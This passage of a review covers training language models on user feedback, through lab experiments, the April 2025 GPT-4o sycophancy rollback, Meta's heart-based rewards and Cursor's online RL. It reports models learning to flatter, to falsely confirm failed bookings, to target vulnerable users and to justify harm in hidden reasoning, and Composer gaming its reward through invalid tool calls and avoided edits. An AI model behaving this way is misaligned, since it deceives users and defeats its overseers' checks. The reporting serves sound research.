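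DiResta and Robertson examined 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. In the early months Grok typically decided within about three minutes, far faster than any crowd, and before late April it accepted 76.5% of factual edits, including edits it had suggested itself. After April 24, 2026, they found no decisions, and archived copies of about 480 pages showed no changes to the text. The log had also become unreliable, because a rewrite of the site in March had apparently caused earlier approvals to appear as rejections, even where the corrected text was still in the article.

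The form for suggesting corrections stayed open, and xAI made no announcement. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for review, and people were still submitting about 216 a week.

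## Laboratory experiments that train models on user feedback

Feedback accurate enough to flag errors can still fail as a reward, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model flatters the user in 1% of its replies, and users give flattery their highest ratings but judge every other reply perfectly. A reviewer would find those ratings very useful. But a batch of 160 replies has an 80% chance of containing some flattery, and training on the best-rated replies in each batch would make the model flatter more and more often. The accurate ratings of the other replies would do little to stop this.

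*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses this effect for models that endorse a user's false belief. When a developer uses a learned reward to select the best of N answers, a larger N shifts the selection towards answers with higher rewards. Mistakes in the ratings of the highest-reward answers then matter far more than the ratings' average accuracy.

### Targeting susceptible users

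Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave the first demonstration with feedback from users rather than paid raters. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. In each round, they collected ratings of the current model's replies, then trained it to produce more replies like the highest-rated ones and fewer like the lowest-rated.

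| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by something harmful, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

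The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and it also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that the advice setting is the least realistic, because users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it and then rated the chatbot higher. The booking setting is more worrying because even a sensible user might give a thumbs-up to a false confirmation if they have no way to know that the tool failed.

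At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with a group in which most users rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while behaving appropriately with the rest. The background information implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers left out that hint.

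Even a large majority of sensible users can't prevent this, because they never see the harmful replies. Training only on the conversations with extreme ratings probably made the problem worse. The original method took 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten rated highest and the ten rated lowest (described in Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, 2026). Only about three of the 160 conversations would involve the susceptible 2% of users, but if those users gave the highest ratings, they would supply nearly a third of the positive examples.

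### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training material, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests would therefore have overestimated the model's safety. Even without the added safety data, the tests often missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the manipulative model scored the same as the original.

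They also had GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. The four versions they tried used a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and vetoed replies as examples of what to avoid. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, a veto stopped the model from falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This steering is harder to detect than a lie about a ticket, which the user would eventually discover.

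The vetoes failed for different reasons in different settings. GPT-4o-mini could recognise most of the harmful replies about therapy and politics, but borderline replies passed the filter, and the model being trained still learned from them to produce harmful ones. In the booking and advice settings, GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognise the manipulation.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers had a trained model reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation.

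### Larger models can be safer or worse

Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings where half the users were susceptible. They measured how much more harmfully each model behaved with susceptible users than with the others. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and harm) but more in the advice (+0.81) and politics (+0.72) settings.

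The difference between therapy and advice seems to come from the cues available to the model. In the therapy setting, the instructions gave the model the role of a therapist and described some users as vulnerable, and larger models responded with more care. In the advice setting, the model was a general assistant and could recognise susceptible users only by their validation-seeking style of writing. Larger models were better at recognising and exploiting that style. When the researchers added the therapist role and the descriptions, and removed the differences in style, the results resembled those for therapy. The advice setting is probably closer to ordinary use, because chatbots usually aren't told which users are vulnerable.

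Safety training, rather than size, protected models in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it did about as much harm as the smallest chat models. The training method may also have helped, since it compared five replies to the same message, and a model can't learn from a reply it never produces. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, only about 5% of these comparisons will include a harmful one. But each run used 600 messages, so about 30 of its 3,000 replies would be harmful at that rate. The method therefore probably protects a model only when harmful replies are much rarer than 1%.

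It was also hard to predict which models would become harmful. Three of the larger models treated both groups of users alike at the start, but came to treat them very differently during training. Of seven existing safety tests, only a sycophancy test strongly predicted the harm, and only in the advice setting.

Harmless behavior could also earn a high rating. For example, asking the user a question raised the score in the therapy and advice settings. But the scores came from a language model that agreed poorly with a second one, so real users might reward different things.

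Training on real feedback can also improve a model. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) used the user's next message to work out which parts of a reply to change. Training this way on raw conversations improved alignment and instruction-following, even when some of the messages were irrelevant. This suggests that the training can tolerate noise, because irrelevant messages push the model in no consistent direction and their effects tend to cancel out. The effects of a consistent preference for flattery would add up instead, and the researchers warn that users' messages may reward misleading answers.

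### A model that learns every night

Most training experiments last only a few rounds. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) ran small Qwen3 models through 127 simulated "lives" of up to a year to see what happens when a model keeps learning from its own work. In most runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. A simulated customer reacted to each attempt. Every night, the model trained on the attempts accepted as lessons, along with recent lessons from earlier nights.

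Kongsilp compared five ways of choosing the lessons. The scores are out of 100 on shopping tasks the model never trained on, and it started at about 13.

| Who chose the lessons | Information used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's scoring system | The true outcome | 63 |
| A fixed rule | The type of reaction the customer gave, with no risk of misreading it | 42 |
| The model | Its own record of the attempt | 27 |
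| The model | Its own record and the customer's words | 23 |
| A separate reader | The request and the customer's reaction, but not the model's work | 40, 23 and 45 for three successive versions |

The three readers faced different conditions, so comparing their scores doesn't rank them fairly. Nearly all the improvement also came from one simple skill, completing a purchase. The untrained model bought something in 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99%, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In runs that "collapsed", the model had almost stopped buying things.

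Models that chose what to learn improved for about a week and then declined. In five runs that each lasted a year, where the model also received customer feedback, the average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A model that learned from true outcomes finished the year at 61. Changing how the model stored what it learned didn't prevent the decline.

The separate reader was a second small model that stayed fixed throughout each run, so the learner couldn't change how it was judged. The first version did fairly well with customers who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then introduced more realistic customers, some of whom were polite about failures. In one case, the model bought nothing for a customer who wanted loafers, and the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second reader gave this the top score, with 92% confidence.

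Three of the five runs with that reader collapsed after the first night and never recovered. Each had by then learned from one to three polite reactions to failure. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14, close to the 62 achieved with true outcomes.

A third, stricter reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if not. In a test on recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells after failures for approval, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. But it also recognized fewer plain statements of satisfaction as approval, 59% compared with 70%.

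With the stricter reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved with true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite farewell. The other four fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons were failures.

Kongsilp doesn't know why they faded, but one possible cause is repetition. These runs gained about two lessons a day, and the nightly review covered the latest 40 to 50, so each lesson stayed in the review for about three weeks. With true outcomes, the model gained about 20 lessons a day, so each lesson stayed for only two or three days. Limiting a true-outcome run to two lessons a day, as Kongsilp suggests, would show whether having so few new lessons caused the fading.

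### One bad night

Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to finish with lower scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that a larger share of failures always went with a lower score. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures, so any lessons it accepts afterwards will be bad. It also comes mostly from differences between ways of choosing lessons. Among runs where the model chose its own lessons, the share of failures was only weakly related to the final score.

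The first night is better evidence, because every run started at about the same level. Of 20 runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those finished with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, 12 finished at 28 or higher, and the one that finished lower never learned anything. Some runs gained enough from fewer than eight good lessons to reach the 50s. With so few lessons, a single error can make up most of a night's training.

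A commercial chatbot would train on far more examples at once, so one mistaken thank-you would matter much less. But if users regularly respond politely to the same kind of failure, collecting more reactions will add more examples that teach the model to repeat it.

### When the user can't see the result

Customers in the shop experiment always knew whether they had got what they wanted. Kongsilp's last experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes flight bookings, shop orders and phone plans while following a written policy. Success depends on the final state of a database that the customer never sees. Another language model played the customer, and the stricter reader chose the lessons.

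The reader interpreted the customers correctly. They were sincerely thankful, but often for work that had failed. For example, one customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't, but the customer called the result perfect and said that was all they needed. Of the 232 conversations that the reader accepted in runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only 47 had succeeded. In the other 80%, customers had thanked the agent for failed work.

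A user's reaction can't reveal a fact the user doesn't know, even to a system that can distinguish politeness from approval. Lang and colleagues showed that collecting more reactions doesn't help if every user has the same limited view.

A user's thanks can even be a sign that the agent failed. In a check before any training, the reader detected approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. Some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request that breaks the rules, and customers may well be happier with an agent that wrongly agrees, although the experiment didn't test this explanation.

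After 30 days of learning from customers' reactions, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4% across all the test tasks, and from 25% to 2% on airline tasks. Some of the overall decline probably came from the nightly training itself, because models that learned only from true successes also fell, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of their training examples were about airlines, and they improved on airline tasks but got worse at the others. There were only three runs of each kind, so the overall difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The difference on airline tasks is much clearer, since every run that learned only from true successes finished at 35% on them.

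The smaller model received equally bad lessons, but its airline and retail scores stayed the same, so false lessons don't always do visible damage within a month.

All of Kongsilp's models were very small, and all the customers were simulated. Kongsilp designed the shop's customers, and the stricter reader's instructions included an example almost identical to the farewell that the previous version had misread. The stricter reader's success in the shop is therefore weak evidence that it would work with real people. The principle about missing information doesn't depend on model size, though a larger model might make better use of the information it has.

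### Separating helpers from trolls

Users can also mislead a model on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a modest amount of dishonest feedback could implant false claims.

Researchers at Meta had already studied how to filter out hostile users. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), they used labels from simulated helpers and trolls to train a program to recognise unsafe messages. To find bad labels, they trained models on part of the data and compared the models' predictions with the remaining labels. They could then remove individual labels that disagreed with the predictions, all labels from users who often disagreed with them, or both.

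The table shows the program's error rate when half the users were trolls. The first group of trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The second group submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labeled them all safe.

| Filter | Trolls who usually gave the wrong label | Trolls who called subtly unsafe messages safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
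| Remove both | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of trolls' data | 8% | 5% |

Judging users by their whole record helped against the first group because those users revealed themselves repeatedly. Against the second group, none of the filters beat ordinary training. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind, so the models had no examples that contradicted the trolls. Like the rater scores on Community Notes, these filters could also misclassify a lone expert as a troll.

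The same group tested filtering on real users of BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot released in 2022. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 30% of participants had hostile conversations with the bot or sent it toxic messages, but much of the feedback from these participants still seemed sincere.

Paid workers then judged samples of the bot's messages, and their judgments can be used to estimate the ratings' coverage and precision. When the judgments are weighted by the number of messages in each category, about 51% of messages with a thumbs-down were bad, compared with 17.5% of unrated messages. But users had given a thumbs-down to only about 6% of the bad messages. "Bad" included nonsensical and off-topic replies, so these figures aren't factual error rates. A reviewer who read only the disliked messages would find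 problems almost three times as often as one who read unrated messages, but if training penalized every disliked message, about half the penalties would be wrong.

Filtering out unreliable users helped only slightly. A reward model trained on 94,428 user ratings agreed with the paid workers' verdicts 80.7% of the time, and filtering raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on only 22,928 ratings from paid workers agreed 88.8% of the time. That comparison favours the paid workers, because their verdicts were also the test standard, but it suggests that most errors in users' ratings didn't come from an easily identifiable group of trolls.

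Combining the two sources of ratings worked best, at 89.2%. Meta trained the final chatbot with user conversations and a reward model that drew on both sources. It gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. Conversations with users can therefore be valuable training material if someone other than the users checks a sample of them.

Feedback also works better when people have the means to judge the answer. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2023), paid workers gave a chatbot tasks that required searching the web. Unlike Kongsilp's airline customers, these workers could see where the process had gone wrong. They could say whether the fault lay in the search, in how the chatbot used the results or in the final reply. When they blamed the use of the results, they saw those results and picked out the relevant part. This detailed feedback improved the chatbot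 more than good or bad ratings did, and a second round of training improved it further.

### Asking after the outcome

If users can't judge the result yet, a developer can delay collecting feedback until they can. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a shopping assistant that knew product details the customer couldn't see. They trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation, and the other on ratings that a language model gave after simulating the purchase and its outcome. The first version learned to make false claims, such as saying a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

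Two hundred people then used one version or the other to make imaginary purchases. Immediately after the conversation, they rated the first version 3.74 out of 5 and the second 3.69, so the ratings barely distinguished the misleading version from the other. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their needs, the first version's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was almost unchanged at 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the second.

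In theory, this can work even if the simulated outcomes aren't perfectly accurate, as long as they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes. But outcomes were easy to work out in this experiment because the researchers had a record of each product's features. For medical or career advice, a simulation could miss the most important consequences.

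Kongsilp suggests using what people do later as feedback, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking, because politeness doesn't influence these actions. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several user behaviours at different times after a reply, instead of one positive reaction. A developer could then notice, for example, that a change to the model was producing more thanks but also more cancellations. Developers would still miss some failures, since a customer who never learns that the agent charged the wrong card has no reason to cancel.

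## Live products: user reactions as reward, user complaints as warning

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong in a live product is the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users' ratings had helped cause this behaviour, which users' complaints then helped expose. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

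### How the update came to flatter

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, and the weight it gives each one shapes the result. It also tests many small changes separately before combining them in an update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the sycophantic GPT‑4o update combined changes to how the company used user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had already used ratings in training, according to its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which it attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

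In its second, more careful account, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that this was widespread.

Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward scores an honest reply 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and a ratings reward scores the flattering one 0.3 higher. If the ratings reward gets 30% of the weight and the primary reward gets the rest, the honest reply still leads by 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.19. Now suppose a different change cuts the honest reply's lead on the primary reward to 0.1. Without the ratings reward, the honest reply is still ahead. With both changes, its lead is 0.7 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = −0.02, so training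 favours the flattering reply.

In this example, undoing either change would fix the problem, so it would be wrong to blame the ratings alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the contribution of the thumbs data is unknown.

### What the tests missed

OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model's replies to prepared prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one, people seemed to like the update.

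The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on much the same evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. If training makes a model better at earning thumbs-ups, the model will tend to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. X's evaluation of its Community Writer has the same weakness. Users' liking for agreeable answers is not limited to ChatGPT, as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues and the Claude ratings studied by Sharma and colleagues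 showed.

### From release to rollback

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users posted screenshots of ChatGPT praising absurd business ideas and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

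Users could say what was wrong in a complaint, which they couldn't do with a thumbs-down. They also posted their conversations, and for a few days thousands of other people could read and judge them. Those readers had no stake in the ideas being praised, so they were better placed to object than someone who had just been told their idea was brilliant.

OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up, but says only that it was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. It doesn't report the number of complaints or the ratings after the release, so we can't tell whether the public outcry caused the rollback or only hastened it. Average ratings may also have stayed high throughout, in which case a developer watching only the average would have seen nothing wrong.

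This fault was easy for users to catch because it appeared suddenly, affected a very large number of people and was obvious to anyone who remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. The goblin habit grew more gradually and took far longer to trace. If a model manipulated only a small group of susceptible users, as in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, there might be no outcry.

OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B results look good, to test for sycophancy before releases, and to try some models with volunteers first. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on ratings, and the rest of the industry hasn't stopped either.

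### Training on hearts

Users of Meta's AI assistant can add a heart, or "Love" reaction, to a reply. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. They preferred hearts to thumbs-ups partly because hearts were more strongly associated with users returning. A ten-point increase in the share of first-day replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that a new user would still be active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. People who enjoy chatting with an AI are probably more likely both to give hearts and to come back, so this association doesn't show that hearts measure quality.

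About one reply in a thousand received a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get one. Its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts across ten versions of the assistant that Meta had tested earlier. Meta then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on this reward, and gave each at least a million real prompts.

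| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The drawbacks affected everyone who used the model, including the great majority who never give hearts. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model rather than from people, so its 16% drop does not directly measure harm. Still, the drop seems to conflict with the claim in the paper's introduction that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

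The goodbyes came from users' habit of adding a heart as they leave. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive a heart as the average message. People were thanking the assistant for the conversation, and may well have been sincere, but training rewarded the farewell. At the higher weight, the model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

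The reward model also sometimes marked down proper refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Meta relied on a separate safety reward to compensate. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would probably stop the pointless goodbyes. But it would not stop the model from telling people pleasant falsehoods unless those falsehoods lowered the helpfulness score.

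### Why Meta demoted user signals

Researchers on a second Meta project also came to distrust user reactions as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes work on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of the underlying model and released eight of them between August 2024 and April 2025. The goal was engagement, measured by how regularly people used the product and how much those people used it. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight released versions improved on the one before, by up to 8.8% on the first measure and 19.4% on the second.

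The main reward came from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies. Meta also built models to predict what users would do, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. In a small study, these predictions largely agreed with the annotators' preferences, but the researchers considered the predictions unsuitable as a direct reward.

Their reasons apply to almost any chatbot. Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question because they wait for the final answer, so a model trained on these ratings learns to answer at length without asking. People also tend to give thumbs-ups at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varies with the activity, so a reward model can predict ratings well by recognising romantic role-play or a request for an image, without judging the reply. A rating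 may also reflect how the user felt about earlier replies.

The failure of version 12 reinforced their caution. On conversations with the public, Meta's reward model scored that version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. On internal test conversations, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Engagement among regular users then fell by 2.9%, and the replies had become full of emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce replies that the reward model could not score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning, and use the predicted user signals only to help choose examples for an earlier stage of training.

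That is a sensible precaution, but it guards against losing engagement, not against misleading people. Version 12 looked like a failure because people used it less. An equally distorted version that kept them talking longer would have passed this test.

### Code that people keep

Programmers' reactions to code are better evidence. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change and displays it as a suggestion that the programmer can accept with one key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a suggestion has probability p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is

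0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gains by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor released updated models to users throughout the day and collected data for the next round of training within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before but had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. The training seems to have mainly taught the model when not to make a suggestion, which is useful, rather than how to write better code.

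Programmers have less reason to be polite about a suggested edit than about a chatbot's reply, because accepting a wrong edit may make the program fail. Cursor also records whether users accept each suggestion it shows, while Meta gets a heart on one reply in a thousand, so Cursor's evidence doesn't depend on the few people who like to leave reactions. And programmers often know what they were about to type, so they can easily spot a wrong suggestion.

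However, people can accept code without checking it, and the students in Wen's study approved many faulty programs even after testing them. Checking whether the edit is still there after the programmer has had time to run it is more informative. Cursor uses this kind of evidence to train Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a version trained on users' responses every five hours, after automated tests for serious regressions.

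In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the measure of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and the model's response time also fell by 10.3%, which could have made users less irritable even if the code was no better.

### How Composer gamed its reward

Better evidence did not prevent the model from exploiting gaps in the reward. Composer uses tools to do things like read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so the model could avoid a negative reward by making one. Training then favoured invalid calls on tasks where the model was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

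The other problem was that Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward. In the simplified Tab reward, a score of 0 for doing nothing makes the model hold back bad suggestions, but a similar rule rewards a model that is supposed to finish a task for putting off the difficult parts.

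Meta's hearts and thumbs pushed the other way, towards asking too few questions. Neither signal showed whether a particular question was worth asking. To judge that, a developer would have to look at what happened next, such as whether the user's answer led to a better result.

Cursor argues that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to get work done will notice it, and each attempt then serves as a bug report. This is plausible for a model that keeps asking questions, but much less so for one that introduces a subtle security hole, which might stay in the code for years and count as a success the whole time. In Cursor's own example, staff caught the problem more by watching a graph than through user complaints.

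### Evidence from companies and from outside

These company accounts describe training with real users, often with randomised comparisons, on a scale no university could match. They are good evidence that training on live signals changes a model's behaviour and usually raises the signal the company trained on. The companies are also unusually frank about failures, but they choose which ones to publish and can't report those they haven't noticed.

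Important numbers are missing too. Han and colleagues removed the values from their chart comparing predicted and actual hearts, and Cursor's posts report percentage changes without margins of error. More importantly, none of the companies had independent reviewers check whether the answers or code in these live tests were correct, so we know that users gave more hearts, chatted for longer or kept more edits, but not whether they were misled less often.

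An academic experiment by Suhr and Artzi, *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, shows what such a check can add. People played a card-collecting game with an AI partner. They gave it written instructions and could press a positive or negative button at any moment as it carried them out. The partner had first learned from recordings of human players, and the researchers retrained it on the feedback after each round of games.

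After each round, other people judged whether a sample of the partner's actions had followed the instructions. By this measure, its accuracy rose by 15.4 percentage points over 11 rounds. The researchers found that only a small part of the improvement came from people learning to give clearer instructions. They also examined 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of the rewards were wrong, a far lower error rate than anyone has found in ordinary chatbot feedback.

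The conditions were close to ideal because players could see everything their partner did, knew what they had asked for, and scored more points if the partner improved. A user who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom has none of these advantages. The experiment is good evidence that training on user feedback can work, and that its success depends heavily on what users can see. It also shows that a developer can measure the result by paying people to check a sample.

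### Reports that go to people

A correction can also go to a person who decides what to do about it, without serving as a reward. The most familiar channel is the feedback button inside a product. OpenAI's tests built from flagged conversations suggest that these reports have some value. But OpenAI, Meta and Cursor don't say in their accounts how many written complaints they received, what share were correct or what share led to a fix, so outsiders can't estimate coverage or precision.

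Flaw disclosure schemes require people to do more than click a button. They are modeled on computer security, where someone who finds a vulnerability reports it privately and gives the company time to fix it before publishing. In 2023, researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and waited 90 days before publishing in November.

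AI flaws often fit badly into bug-reporting schemes designed for software. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of the model's answers, saying they are rarely separate bugs that someone can fix directly. In 2025, a large group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that developers accept a much wider range of flaws, use a standard report form and protect good-faith testers from legal action. They also proposed a shared system for passing reports between companies, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

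In August 2024, a trial of this approach had 495 people test OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They could earn money by showing that the model's documentation misdescribed its abilities or risks, and a panel from the institute decided whether to change the documentation. Reports had to meet a clear standard of proof, unlike a thumbs-down, but the developer judged the complaints about its own model.

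### Audits by users

In a user-led audit, ordinary people investigate a system together instead of reporting separate faults. In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones, and hundreds of them posted test images. Twitter then ran its own analysis and reported in 2021 that the cropping departed from equal treatment by 4% in favour of white people and 8% in favour of women. It stopped using the software to crop most photos on phones.

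The users had found a real bias, but their examples made it look larger than it was, because they had less reason to post images that didn't show it. The users identified what to test, and the company, which had the software, measured it. This is a good division of labour for a warning system, but it depended on the company's willingness to publish the results.

Audits can also be more systematic. In 2022 Michelle Lam and colleagues at Stanford gave 17 people without technical training a tool for examining software that detects toxic comments. The tool used a few ratings from each person to predict their views on many other comments, then showed where the software's ratings differed. Participants rediscovered known problems and raised neglected ones, such as the software missing veiled hatred and flagging slurs that the groups concerned had reclaimed. Some of these findings reflect the local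 knowledge that users might be expected to supply. The study was small, though, and there is no agreed standard for what counts as toxic.

### California's public channel

The law has begun to give users a way to report problems without going through the developer. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let the public and developers of the most powerful models report "critical safety incidents". The office now runs a confidential online portal for these reports.

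Very few user corrections would qualify. The law covers death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Users could seldom see such deception. A false medical answer would not normally count, nor would the flattery of April 2025.

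Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, and large ones face a penalty of up to $1 million if they don't. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but only permits it to review reports from the public. The form asks members of the public why the event qualifies and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model, which an outsider will rarely know.

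The law also requires developers to give people a way to contact them, but it doesn't require them to reply. The Cal OES web page that links to the portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, doesn't list the number of reports received. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary, with names removed, of the incidents it has reviewed. It may leave out reports from the public that it chooses not to review, and the reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law.

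Under the same law, large developers must let employees who handle these risks report dangers anonymously and must send anyone who does so a monthly update on the investigation, but members of the public have no such right.
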